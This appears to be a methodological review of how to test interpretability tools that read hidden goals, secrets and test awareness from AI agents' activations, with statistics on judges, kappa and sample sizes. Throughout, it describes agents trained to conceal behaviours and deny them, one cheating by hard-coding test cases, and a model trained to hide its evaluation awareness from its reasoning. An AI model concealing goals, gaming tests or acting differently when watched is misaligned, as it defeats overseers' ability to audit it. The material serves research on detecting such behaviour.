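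The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each agent and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, which happened in 35.5% of runs when it had no extra tools. Tools that read or alter activations, including Activation Oracles, had quite different effects depending on the agent's training:

| How the agent learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of activation tools on the success rate |
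|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Chats | Imitation | Almost none, about 34% either way |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

One document-trained agent was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 14 of 16 with an Activation Oracle. But Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 agents, including this one. None of the 12 had been trained with KTO, so the tools may do worse on KTO agents partly because nobody adjusted them for such agents.

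These percentages also depend as much on the auditor as on the tool. For an agent that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An interpreter could be fairly accurate and still do badly in such a test, so it's better to score its reports directly as well.

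### An agent with a different label for each prompt

A Taboo agent has the same secret in every conversation, whereas *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an agent whose hidden state changes from prompt to prompt. That state is a belief rather than a goal: whether the model thinks someone is testing it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents about fictional models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. Whether the sign appears provides a label for each prompt, which an interpreter has to predict from activations that come before the sign.

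The label responds to what the model has been told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers, rising to 94.3% when the prompt said that the model was under evaluation. When the prompt said the opposite, the rate stayed below 1% on every dataset tested. But the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice test, but in only 0.4% on a set of tasks with simulated tools, even when the prompt said that these were an evaluation. An interpreter that correctly reported a suspicion of testing on those tasks might therefore be marked wrong.

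The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the sign above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best Activation Oracle setting had a median AUC of 0.632 across four datasets, compared with 0.580 for the same network without the oracle's training. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717. On one of the four datasets, the opening word of the prompt's instructions predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well there without reading the agent's state.

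None of these methods is reliable, but the interpreters may not be the only cause. They did best on activations from just before the model began to reason, and the label also counts cases where the model recognises a test later. In some of the misses, the activations may not yet have contained any sign that the model recognised a test.

### Do these agents make the task too easy?

Most of these agents come from fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that this leaves a trace that is much easier to read than a naturally acquired goal would be. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at the first few tokens. For each token position, they calculated the average difference

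δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h_before and h_after are the activations of the two models on the same text. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but δ did. One agent had learned to love cats. When they added a multiple of δ to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". Across 33 agents, an auditor that had this information and could send five messages identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An auditor that could send 50 messages but had no such information managed 39%.

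Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model predicts them better by always representing cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the agent's activations along δ with the original model's. The agent's predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, as expected, but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested.

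An interpreter could therefore report "cats" for the cat-loving agent even while the agent is helping with a tax return, and pass the check. The report would be true and based on the activations, but it might reflect a trace of training that has little effect on the agent's choices. An agent that acquired its goal during broad training might have no such trace. Minder and colleagues found little or none after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

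The usual remedy is to mix ordinary data into the fine-tuning set so that the examples no longer share one subject. The training data for the Taboo and User Gender agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested was 90% ordinary chat. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding even one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data substantially weakened the trace. With equal parts, no auditor averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for finding the broad subject.

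The Taboo results also suggest that mixing ordinary chat into the training data matters. Cywiński and colleagues first trained Taboo agents without it, and on those agents, methods that read activations beat every text-based method. On the agents trained with 90% chat, the best of those methods scored only 4%, so much of their earlier success probably depended on the trace. The oracle's 21% is more impressive because it comes from these harder agents.

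But mixing doesn't always remove the trace. Karvonen and colleagues trained six agents to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixing in 50% ordinary chat. They then collected the activation differences on the barista joke. Auditors using either an Activation Oracle or Minder and colleagues' method still scored about 2 out of 5, so they could often tell the subject of the fine-tuning from an unrelated prompt.

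Mixing in ordinary data can also weaken the behaviour under study. In one small Llama model, a little unrelated text removed the trace, but the model also learned less of what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Training on bad advice sometimes makes a model misbehave on other subjects, and Karvonen and colleagues had hoped to test whether the oracle could detect this. With 50% chat data, only one of their six agents misbehaved in this way to any significant degree, in 18% of its answers. Anyone who mixes in ordinary data should therefore repeat the label check and remeasure δ afterwards.

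It is better to use agents whose hidden state changes from prompt to prompt. A constant trace can't reveal which instruction a Secret Side Constraint agent has just received, or whether a particular prompt looks like a test. The Activation Oracle's lead on these agents was small, at 59% against 52% in one case and an AUC of 0.632 against 0.580 in the other. The comparison methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but interpreters haven't yet shown a large advantage where constant traces don't help.

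Even then, a goal that researchers instil in one short round of fine-tuning may be stored differently from one that develops over long training, and mixing in more chat data can't settle whether it is.

### Five levels of holding out

A good score is stronger evidence when the test cases differ more from the interpreter's training cases. Five differences matter most, and each one researchers add makes the test more severe.

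A test on reworded questions keeps the agents, environments and goals the same. A good score supports the claim that the interpreter's answers don't depend on particular phrases. This is worth checking because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved the scores of their question-answering interpreters by about 10% in either direction.

Holding out environments tests the interpreter on familiar agents in unfamiliar situations. A good score supports using it to monitor those agents. However, if each agent has only one goal, the interpreter may have learned only to recognise the agents.

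**New goals.** A familiar agent pursues a goal that was never a correct answer during the interpreter's training. Pan and colleagues ran a similar test with new personas on the same model. A good score shows that the interpreter can do more than choose from a list of learned answers.

**New agents** are networks whose activations were not in the interpreter's training data. A good score on them supports claims about other agents built the same way from the same starting model. Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Taboo agents reach this level.

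**New ways of instilling a goal.** The test agents acquired their goals by a method that was not used on any of the training agents. A good score is some reason to trust the interpreter on an agent with an unfamiliar history. *AuditBench* found that tools that helped with one kind of training did harm with another, so this level needs its own test.

### Splitting the crystal agents

The three crystal agents are too few for this because there is only one per colour. A new colour always means a new agent, so the researchers couldn't tell which caused a drop in the score. They need networks that can each pursue several colours. A symbol at the start of each run could tell the network which of five colours to collect. Each network would have its own symbols, and the interpreter would receive activations only from after the symbol had disappeared. The researchers would train all of the networks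 from copies of one starting network, because an interpreter can't be expected to read a network whose activations are organised completely differently.

They make 40 networks, 30 by rewarding them for the right colour and 10 by having them imitate a script. They check the labels of all 40 as before, then divide them up:

- The interpreter trains on 20 of the reward-trained networks. It sees only runs in which they pursue red, yellow or green, in grids without walls, and it practises with eight wordings of the question.
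- The researchers use another four reward-trained networks to choose the layer and any other settings.
- They keep the last six reward-trained networks and all 10 script-trained ones for testing. They also hold back blue, purple, all grids with walls and two wordings.

Every colour must be equally common in both kinds of grid, or the walls will make the answer predictable. The researchers can then run five tests, each adding one difference. The question always offers all five colours, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The scores are invented.

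| What is new | Networks | Colours pursued | Grids | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 20 from training | Red, yellow, green | Open | 96% |
| + grids | 20 from training | Red, yellow, green | Walled | 91% |
| + goals | 20 from training | Blue, purple | Walled | 86% |
| + agents | 6 reward-trained | Blue, purple | Walled | 48% |
| + way of instilling | 10 script-trained | Blue, purple | Walled | 45% |

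This interpreter can report new goals, but it does much worse on new networks. It has probably learned peculiarities of the 20 networks it trained on, and training it on more might help. For now, the researchers can claim that it works on those 20, including for colours it wasn't trained to report. If its score had collapsed when they introduced blue and purple, that would have suggested it had only learned to choose between three answers.

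The score hardly falls any further in the last row, but this is only limited reassurance because the row is based on 10 networks, and asking each network more questions doesn't increase that number. If the score had fallen sharply, the researchers would have had to check whether the script-trained networks represent colours in a form the interpreter can read.

An Activation Oracle that has never been trained on crystals faces all of these differences at once. The researchers don't need to reserve networks to train it, but they still need some to choose its settings.

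Reward training and script imitation both aim at a goal the researchers chose. Agents that accidentally learned a different goal, such as Agent B, can serve as a final test group once the researchers have confirmed these agents' new labels.

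## Measuring agreement and its uncertainty

The same interpreter can score very differently on the same agents depending on whether researchers have it choose from a list of goals, ask it a yes/no question, or let it write freely and then decide whether the text matches the label.

### Lists, yes/no questions and free text

A list of possible answers makes scoring easy, but it gives the interpreter information that someone auditing an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested Activation Oracles on Taboo agents, which give hints about a secret word. One oracle found the word in 22% of cases when it wrote freely and in 59% when it had to choose among the 20 possible words. Only the 22% figure is relevant to an auditor without a list. A list also prevents the interpreter from reporting any goal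 that isn't on it, so Agent B, which takes the nearest crystal, would have to be labelled red, yellow or green. Adding "something else" as an option helps, as long as it is sometimes the right answer.

An interpreter may also favour an option because of its place in the list. The best evidence on this comes from language models that judge other models' answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 such judges pick the better of two answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Qwen 3 8B was still consistent when asked again, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95. Repeating a question won't expose the problem, because a model that always picked the first option would be perfectly consistent. Researchers need to vary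 the order and average the results.

Accuracy on yes/no questions can miss a signal when an oracle defaults to one answer. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, and its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question is. But this oracle tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and its AUC was 0.83. AUC can be high even when the oracle's actual answers are useless. Turning the probabilities into decisions requires a cut-off, and choosing one requires labelled cases.

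Free-text answers are closest to how an auditor would use an interpreter, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. When Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracle about fictional people's favourite foods and sports, they searched its answer for the correct word, allowing synonyms for about ten attributes. This method works for answers like "ice hockey" but less well for goals, because a search for "green" would also match "avoids green crystals".

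A judge model can handle such cases, but it must also handle vague answers. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), an oracle answered 77 questions about a model's reasoning on problems in maths, physics and logic, and the judge, Claude Opus, classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A judge instructed to check only whether a report contradicts the label would pass "The agent is pursuing an objective in the grid", which is true of every crystal agent. A better test is whether the report would be wrong for an agent with a different goal.

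Reporting only the score from the best of several wordings can inflate it by several points, whatever the form of the question. Suppose the interpreter's true accuracy is 60% with each of four wordings, and the researchers test each wording on a separate set of 100 cases. The standard error of each score is about 5 points, and the best of the four will average about 65%. With 12 combinations of layer and wording, the best will average about 68%. Torrielli and colleagues avoided choosing among wordings by using three questions throughout and pooling the answers.

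### Checking the judge

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether a natural language autoencoder's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed that Claude suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them, which means they disagreed on five or six.

The value of 97% agreement depends on how many of the descriptions mentioned a test and how the researchers use the judgements. If only 5% mentioned a test, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed 95% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 descriptions from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware of a test if the judge flagged any of them. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag about 39% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. It flagged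 only 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms must therefore have been much rarer than 1% on that material, which is more reassuring than the 97% agreement.

Two of the researchers tuned a second judge, which graded the reports of auditing agents, by marking 22 reports by hand and adjusting the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then froze the instructions. Because they had tuned the judge on those 22 reports, the match is weak evidence that it would agree with them on new ones. Even a perfect match on 22 new reports would be consistent with an error rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence.

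A judge's errors can push a score in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the effect. Let θ be the true share of correct reports, q₁ the share of correct reports that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong reports that it rejects. On average, the judge accepts a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct reports and rejects 70% of wrong ones. An interpreter that is right 40% of the time will appear to be right 54% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time. A lenient judge therefore flatters weak interpreters most and makes the gap between weak and strong ones look smaller. Lee and colleagues reverse the formula, using a correction that dates from 1978:

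θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the weaker interpreter, this gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.4, as it should. But researchers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from reports that people have graded. With 100 correct and 100 wrong reports graded by hand, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected figure of 40% a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Having the judge mark more reports won't reduce that margin.

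The hand-graded reports should resemble the ones the judge will mark. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, and its agreement with human graders was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. A second judge model helps less than one might expect. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. The cases on which they disagreed are still worth human review, since people also disagreed more often on those.

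### Agreement by chance

Some interpreters give much the same answer regardless of the input. Jakkli and colleagues used an oracle to predict the results of arithmetic problems from a model's activations, and its predictions included "10" and "12" for every problem. If most of the crystal agents were seeking green, an interpreter like this could score well by repeating "green".

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let pₒ be the observed agreement, and pₑ the agreement to expect if the two sides gave each answer as often as they do but with no connection between them. Then

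κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the only two colours are red and green, and the interpreter and the describer each say "green" in 80% of cases. By chance, both would say "green" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "red" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.68. If they actually agree in 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

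The breakdown by colour explains the lower figure. Of 1,000 cases, the interpreter and the describer both label 725 "green" and 125 "red", and they disagree on the other 150. The interpreter therefore matches 91% of the describer's "green" labels but only 62.5% of the "red" ones. The overall agreement of 85% is misleading if red is the goal that worries the researchers.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 67% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.31.

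Kappa falls when one label is very common, even if errors are rare. Most labels in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) were "correct", so the paper also reports an adjusted kappa. With two possible labels, this sets chance agreement at 50% and equals 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.70 in the crystal example. But an interpreter that always output "green" would match 80% of the labels and get an adjusted kappa of 0.60, while its ordinary kappa would be 0. It is safer to report the match rate for each goal separately and to test equal numbers of agents with each goal.

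A judge's kappa is easier to assess alongside the kappa between human raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between a judge model and the consensus of five experts on whether an answer came from memory. This is within the range for pairs of experts, 0.62 to 0.88, though it might look mediocre on its own.

### When some labels are wrong

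These calculations treat the labels as true. Suppose there are two possible goals, the interpreter is right in 90% of cases, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the interpreter and the label are both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. They are both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, where they also agree because there is only one wrong answer. Agreement is therefore 82%, which understates the interpreter's accuracy by 8 points. If the interpreter and the describer are wrong in exactly the same cases, agreement is 100%, which overstates it by 10 points.

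Researchers who have checked the labels against the agents' behaviour can narrow this down. Let a be the agreement, d the share of labels that are wrong, and w the share of cases in which the label is wrong and the interpreter repeats the error. The interpreter is right when it agrees with a true label, which happens in a − w of cases, or disagrees with a false one, which happens in d − w. So

accuracy = a + d − 2w

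When 10% of the labels are wrong and agreement is 82%, the share of cases where the interpreter repeats a false label (w) could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and its accuracy anywhere from 92% down to 72%. At 97% agreement, its accuracy must be between 87% and 93%. But agreement that high should worry the researchers, because the interpreter must have repeated a false label in at least 7% of cases. If its errors were independent of the describer's, its expected agreement could not exceed 90%, the level a perfect interpreter would reach.

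When there are more than two possible goals, an interpreter that disagrees with a false label may still be wrong, so the formula gives only an upper limit on accuracy. Wrong answers are also less likely to match by accident when there are many possible goals, so if the interpreter often gives the same wrong answer as the describer, the two probably share a source of error.

### How many cases, and how many agents

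Suppose the interpreter matches the label in all 300 test cases. If its true rate of disagreement were e, the chance of 300 matches would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when e is about 1%, so the researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

That holds only if the 300 cases are independent. Suppose they come from 20 agents, with 15 questions about each, and the interpreter either reads an agent correctly every time or fails every time. The last 14 questions about each agent then add no information, so the researchers have only 20 independent cases. Setting (1 − e)²⁰ to 5% gives a bound of about 14%.

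The truth usually lies between these extremes, but the researchers can't tell where from a perfect score, because there are no failures to check for clustering. They should therefore report 14% unless they have other evidence that results vary within an agent.

Published results suggest that clustering by agent is severe. Torrielli and colleagues tested each oracle on 20 Taboo agents, with 300 samples per agent. On Qwen3-8B, the most common of 20 sampled answers was correct in 40% of cases overall, but in 83% for the agent hiding "moon" and 12% for the one hiding "rock". The 95% margin of error on the 40% is about 10 percentage points when calculated from the spread among the 20 agents, but would be about 1 point if all 6,000 samples were independent. The 6,000 samples are roughly as informative as 110 independent ones for estimating how the oracle would do on a new agent.

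More agents would help only if they really differ. An interpreter that succeeded on all 56 *AuditBench* agents would have an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate. But if success depends entirely on which of the 14 behaviours an agent has, the bound is about 19%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating what kind of randomness an interval represents. Here that means stating whether the interval accounts for variation in the choice of questions, agents or goals, and whether it includes the judge's errors.

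Any such bound applies only to cases like the ones sampled. If all 20 agents acquired their goals through brief fine-tuning, the 14% bound does not apply to an agent whose goal developed over long training. The bound also measures only disagreement with the labels, so it does not cover errors that the interpreter and the describer share.

### Confidence in a single report

Users can't tell from an average score which reports to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, and the wording of those answers doesn't show the low confidence. A confidence score would help if it were calibrated, meaning that reports with a confidence of 80% were right 80% of the time.

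Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting such a score, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They took 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle, using 20 agents, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question. The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is best. The AUC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

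| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
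| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The last method calculated how probable each of the 20 words was as the oracle's answer and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The most probable word was the answer, and its rescaled probability was the confidence. This method gave the most correct answers and the best AUC on every oracle. Its AUC beat those of the written word's probability and the sampled answers in all 1,000 random redraws of the 20 secret words.

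Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain from scoring candidates to competition between words. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right answer. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. In those cases, scoring the candidates found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a blind guess. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, scoring the candidates identified it in about a quarter of cases. A free-text failure therefore doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

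An auditor looking for an unknown goal can't draw up such a list, but can use agreement among sampled answers as a reasonable substitute. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per case on a Taboo test and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. The confidence score an oracle writes is no use, because one oracle wrote "100" almost every time and another was on average more confident when it was wrong.

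Researchers can also use labelled cases to correct a confidence score, but the correction may not carry over to new agents. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction to half of their Qwen3-8B samples, and the calibration error of the written word's probability on the other half was 0.018. The error rose to 0.128 when the two halves came from agents with different secret words.

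## Checking that the answers come from the agent's internals

An interpreter can match the describer's labels on hundreds of new cases without ever reading a goal from the agent's activations. It might instead recover the agent's input or past actions from the activations and infer the goal from those. Its report would then depend on the activations, but someone with the input or a record of the actions could have written the same report without them.

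### Recovering the input text

An interpreter given activations from a whole text can often recover the text and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues, in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this "text inversion". They think Activation Oracles are likely to be good at it, because the oracles train mostly on predicting nearby words. To make text inversion harder, Karvonen and colleagues built two thirds of their yes/no training examples from a single activation each.

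Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from a model's activations. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the text another copy had read from that copy's activations. With activations from every token, it reproduced new texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. Those reconstructions kept the general sentence structure but not the names, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

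### A benchmark that doesn't need activations

In the study, which first circulated in September 2025, Li and colleagues asked whether interpreters provide privileged information, meaning information available from the agent's internal state but not from its input or by prompting it. They began with a benchmark that Pan and colleagues, among others, had used to show that interpreters work. The agent reads a snippet of text about, say, a New Zealand coin or an athlete. The interpreter must then supply a related fact that the snippet may not state, such as the country's currency or the athlete's position. The benchmark covers six categories of fact, and an answer is correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

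As an input-only baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the snippet and the question as plain text. They also tried a two-step method in which one model recovered the snippet from the activations and another answered from the recovered text. The table gives the average score over the six categories for Llama and for Ministral, a model of similar size.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
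|---|---|---|
| Interpreter trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained interpreter | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Recovered text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the interpreter gained nothing from the activations, though results varied by task. The Llama interpreter beat the input-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lost to it on where foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Equal scores don't prove that the interpreter recovers the input text, because two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. But a benchmark on which they tie can't show how the interpreter reached its answers.

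When the interpreter is a copy of the agent, both contain the same facts about currencies and sports, so it's hard to tell which model's information a report reflects. Li and colleagues therefore also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. It gave fairly sensible answers to questions like those in its training data, but it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six categories, where a Llama interpreter had scored between 0.41 and 0.84. For a snippet about paella, it gave Japan as the country of origin. Li and colleagues concede that they may not have trained it well enough. A different model is a good control in principle, because if only the agent contains the information needed for a correct answer, that answer must have come from the agent. But failures will be hard to interpret until such interpreters work better.

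### Facts that only the agent knows

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and taught an agent about them. Their dataset, PersonaQA, has 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite sport. For each person, they generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews and fine-tuned the agent on these. The agent then processed only "My name is" and the person's name, and the interpreter had to supply the attributes. There are three versions:

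- In the original, the attributes suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the attributes are real but belong to other people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball.

On the original version, an interpreter trained on LatentQA named the right country for 72% of people, compared with 36% for the input-only model. On the shuffled version, the figures fell to 3% and 2%. On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on every attribute, although the agent itself could recall between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute.

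The most revealing test used the agent that had learned the shuffled facts. The interpreter gave the country this agent had learned in 3% of cases, and the country that suits the name in 94%. So the interpreter was almost certainly getting the name from the activations and guessing the country from it.

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch. They trained an interpreter on facts about a fantasy world, then gave it activations from an ordinary Llama, which had no information about that world. A faithful interpreter should have got every question wrong, but this one scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of its correct answers.

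They conclude that the earlier benchmark can show whether information about the input survives in the activations, but not whether an interpreter can report anything the agent has added. They still think interpreters are promising, and suggest testing them on questions that the agent and the interpreter would answer differently from the same text. If the agent's activations then change the interpreter's answer, that is some evidence that the interpreter is reading those activations.

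### The reply from Activation Oracles

To address this challenge, Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained interpreter, the Activation Oracle, on their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, since the original isn't public. Their version has 100 people and 500 texts about each. On open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", an untrained interpreter was right about 5% of the time and the Activation Oracle about 14%, on average across three open models. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time, but an interpreter trained only on LatentQA did about as well.

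Text recovery can't explain the rise from 5% to 14%, because the text doesn't contain the answers and shuffling makes the name useless as a clue. But some of the rise may come from the format of the answers. A trained oracle gives short, definite answers, which will sometimes be right by luck when the true value is a common one, such as football. Running the same oracle on activations from the original model, which has never learned about these people, would show how often this happens.

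It's also unclear how high a perfect interpreter could score. The fine-tuned agents were right more than 80% of the time on open questions but only about 55% of the time on yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. An agent could often name Maria Silva's favourite sport, but did little better than chance when asked whether it was hockey. The agents seem to retrieve a fact only when the question resembles their training texts. If so, the activations from "My name is Maria Silva" may not contain her favourite sport. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe directly on the activations for a related dataset, and it got only about 25% right, which is consistent with this.

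The oracle did better than the agents on the yes/no questions for two of the model families. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it may have access to information that the agent uses poorly in that format. A simpler explanation is that the oracle's training included yes/no questions.

A goal might be stored the same way. An agent could head for green in every grid while its activations on an unrelated prompt contain no information about green. A fair test therefore needs activations recorded while the goal is affecting the agent's choices.

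### Baselines without activations

Researchers should train the input-only baseline on the same questions and labels as the interpreter, with text in place of activations. On the original PersonaQA, the Ministral interpreter named the right country for every person, and the input-only model did so for 3%. That gap is not strong evidence that the interpreter read the activations, because both scored 1% on the shuffled version. The interpreter had learned to give a brief answer, and it could guess the country from the person's name. The input-only model mostly refused or hit the 20-token limit before giving an answer.

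If the interpreter beats a baseline that is given only the text, it is using information that the text doesn't reveal, though that information may not be the agent's goal. If the two tie, the test doesn't show whether the interpreter reads the goal, and the researchers need cases where the text is less informative.

A behaviour-only baseline predicts the agent's goal from its moves so far, without access to activations. Goal-recognition researchers have built strong ones. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) trained one imitation of an agent for each possible goal, using seven recorded paths per goal. Given the start of a new path, their program picks the goal whose imitation best predicts the moves. They tested it in a 9-by-9 grid with six possible goals and scored it by F1, which penalises both missed goals and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. Their best version scored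 0.58 after 10% of the path, 0.85 after 20% and 0.92 after 30%. An interpreter that reads activations from a third of the way along a path could therefore do very well just by tracking the moves.

The baseline should learn from the agent's own runs, because agents have habits. In one experiment, several routes to the goal were equally short, but the agent always took the same one. Elhadad and colleagues' method identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of the path, while a method that learned each goal by reinforcement learning, without seeing the agent's runs, did no better than chance. A baseline that ignores such habits would make the interpreter look better than it is. Elhadad and colleagues' method has to choose from a known list of goals, so it is better suited to the crystal agents than to a search for an unknown goal.

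If the interpreter beats a good behaviour-only baseline, it has information that the moves don't reveal. If the two perform equally well, the researchers should record the activations earlier in the run, ideally before the first move.

### Activations from the wrong agent or the wrong run

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change which agent's activations the interpreter receives. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one natural language autoencoder to three Taboo agents built from the same model and given the same prompt. The autoencoder gave three different answers, which can't be explained by it recovering the prompt's text from the activations. Identical answers would have had to come from the text, the question or the interpreter's own expectations.

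This control also exposes words that an interpreter produces for almost any agent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each agent's secret word appeared in descriptions of the other agents. Most words rarely did, but for one model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of agents that were hiding something else. Much of the method's apparent success with the agent that was hiding "book" was therefore little evidence that it had detected the secret.

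An interpreter can pass this test by recognising the agent, for example from the constant trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves. A stricter version takes both sets of activations from the same agent in two different states. Bauer and colleagues include a similar test in their benchmark. They take activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, give them to the oracle, and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. If they do, the oracle isn't just reading those tokens, though it may be recovering some of the earlier text.

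Shuffling gives each question the activations from a different, randomly chosen run. The score should then fall to chance. Whatever remains above chance comes from the questions or from some answers being more common than others. If the score hardly falls, the activations contribute almost nothing to it.

Shuffling can leave some activations in place. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) injected one language model's activations into another and, as a control, shuffled them only among prompts of equal length. Thirteen prompts had no match in length and got their own activations back, so the paper repeated the test on the other 383. It also replaced the activations with random vectors of the same magnitude, and the score fell to zero. An interpreter may fail on random vectors only because they are unlike anything in its training, so they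 are a weaker control for it than shuffled activations.

### Untrained interpreters and random labels

An untrained interpreter is a copy of the agent that receives the activations without having learned to describe them. If it does as well as the trained interpreter, the training added nothing, but the answer may still be in the activations. Li and colleagues point out that such a copy may simply continue the agent's own computation. If the trained interpreter does better, the training helped, but perhaps only by teaching it what a good answer looks like.

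Comparing the untrained interpreter with the input-only model is fair only if both get the same number of tries. In Li and colleagues' tests, the untrained interpreter produced 32 outputs for each activation and was marked correct if any of them was right. On the shuffled PersonaQA, it scored 0.24 on favourite sports and 0.27 on board games, while the input-only model scored 0.03 and 0. When they gave the input-only model 32 tries as well, it scored 0.19 on both. The untrained interpreter's results were also unstable. Its average on the six categories of fact rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

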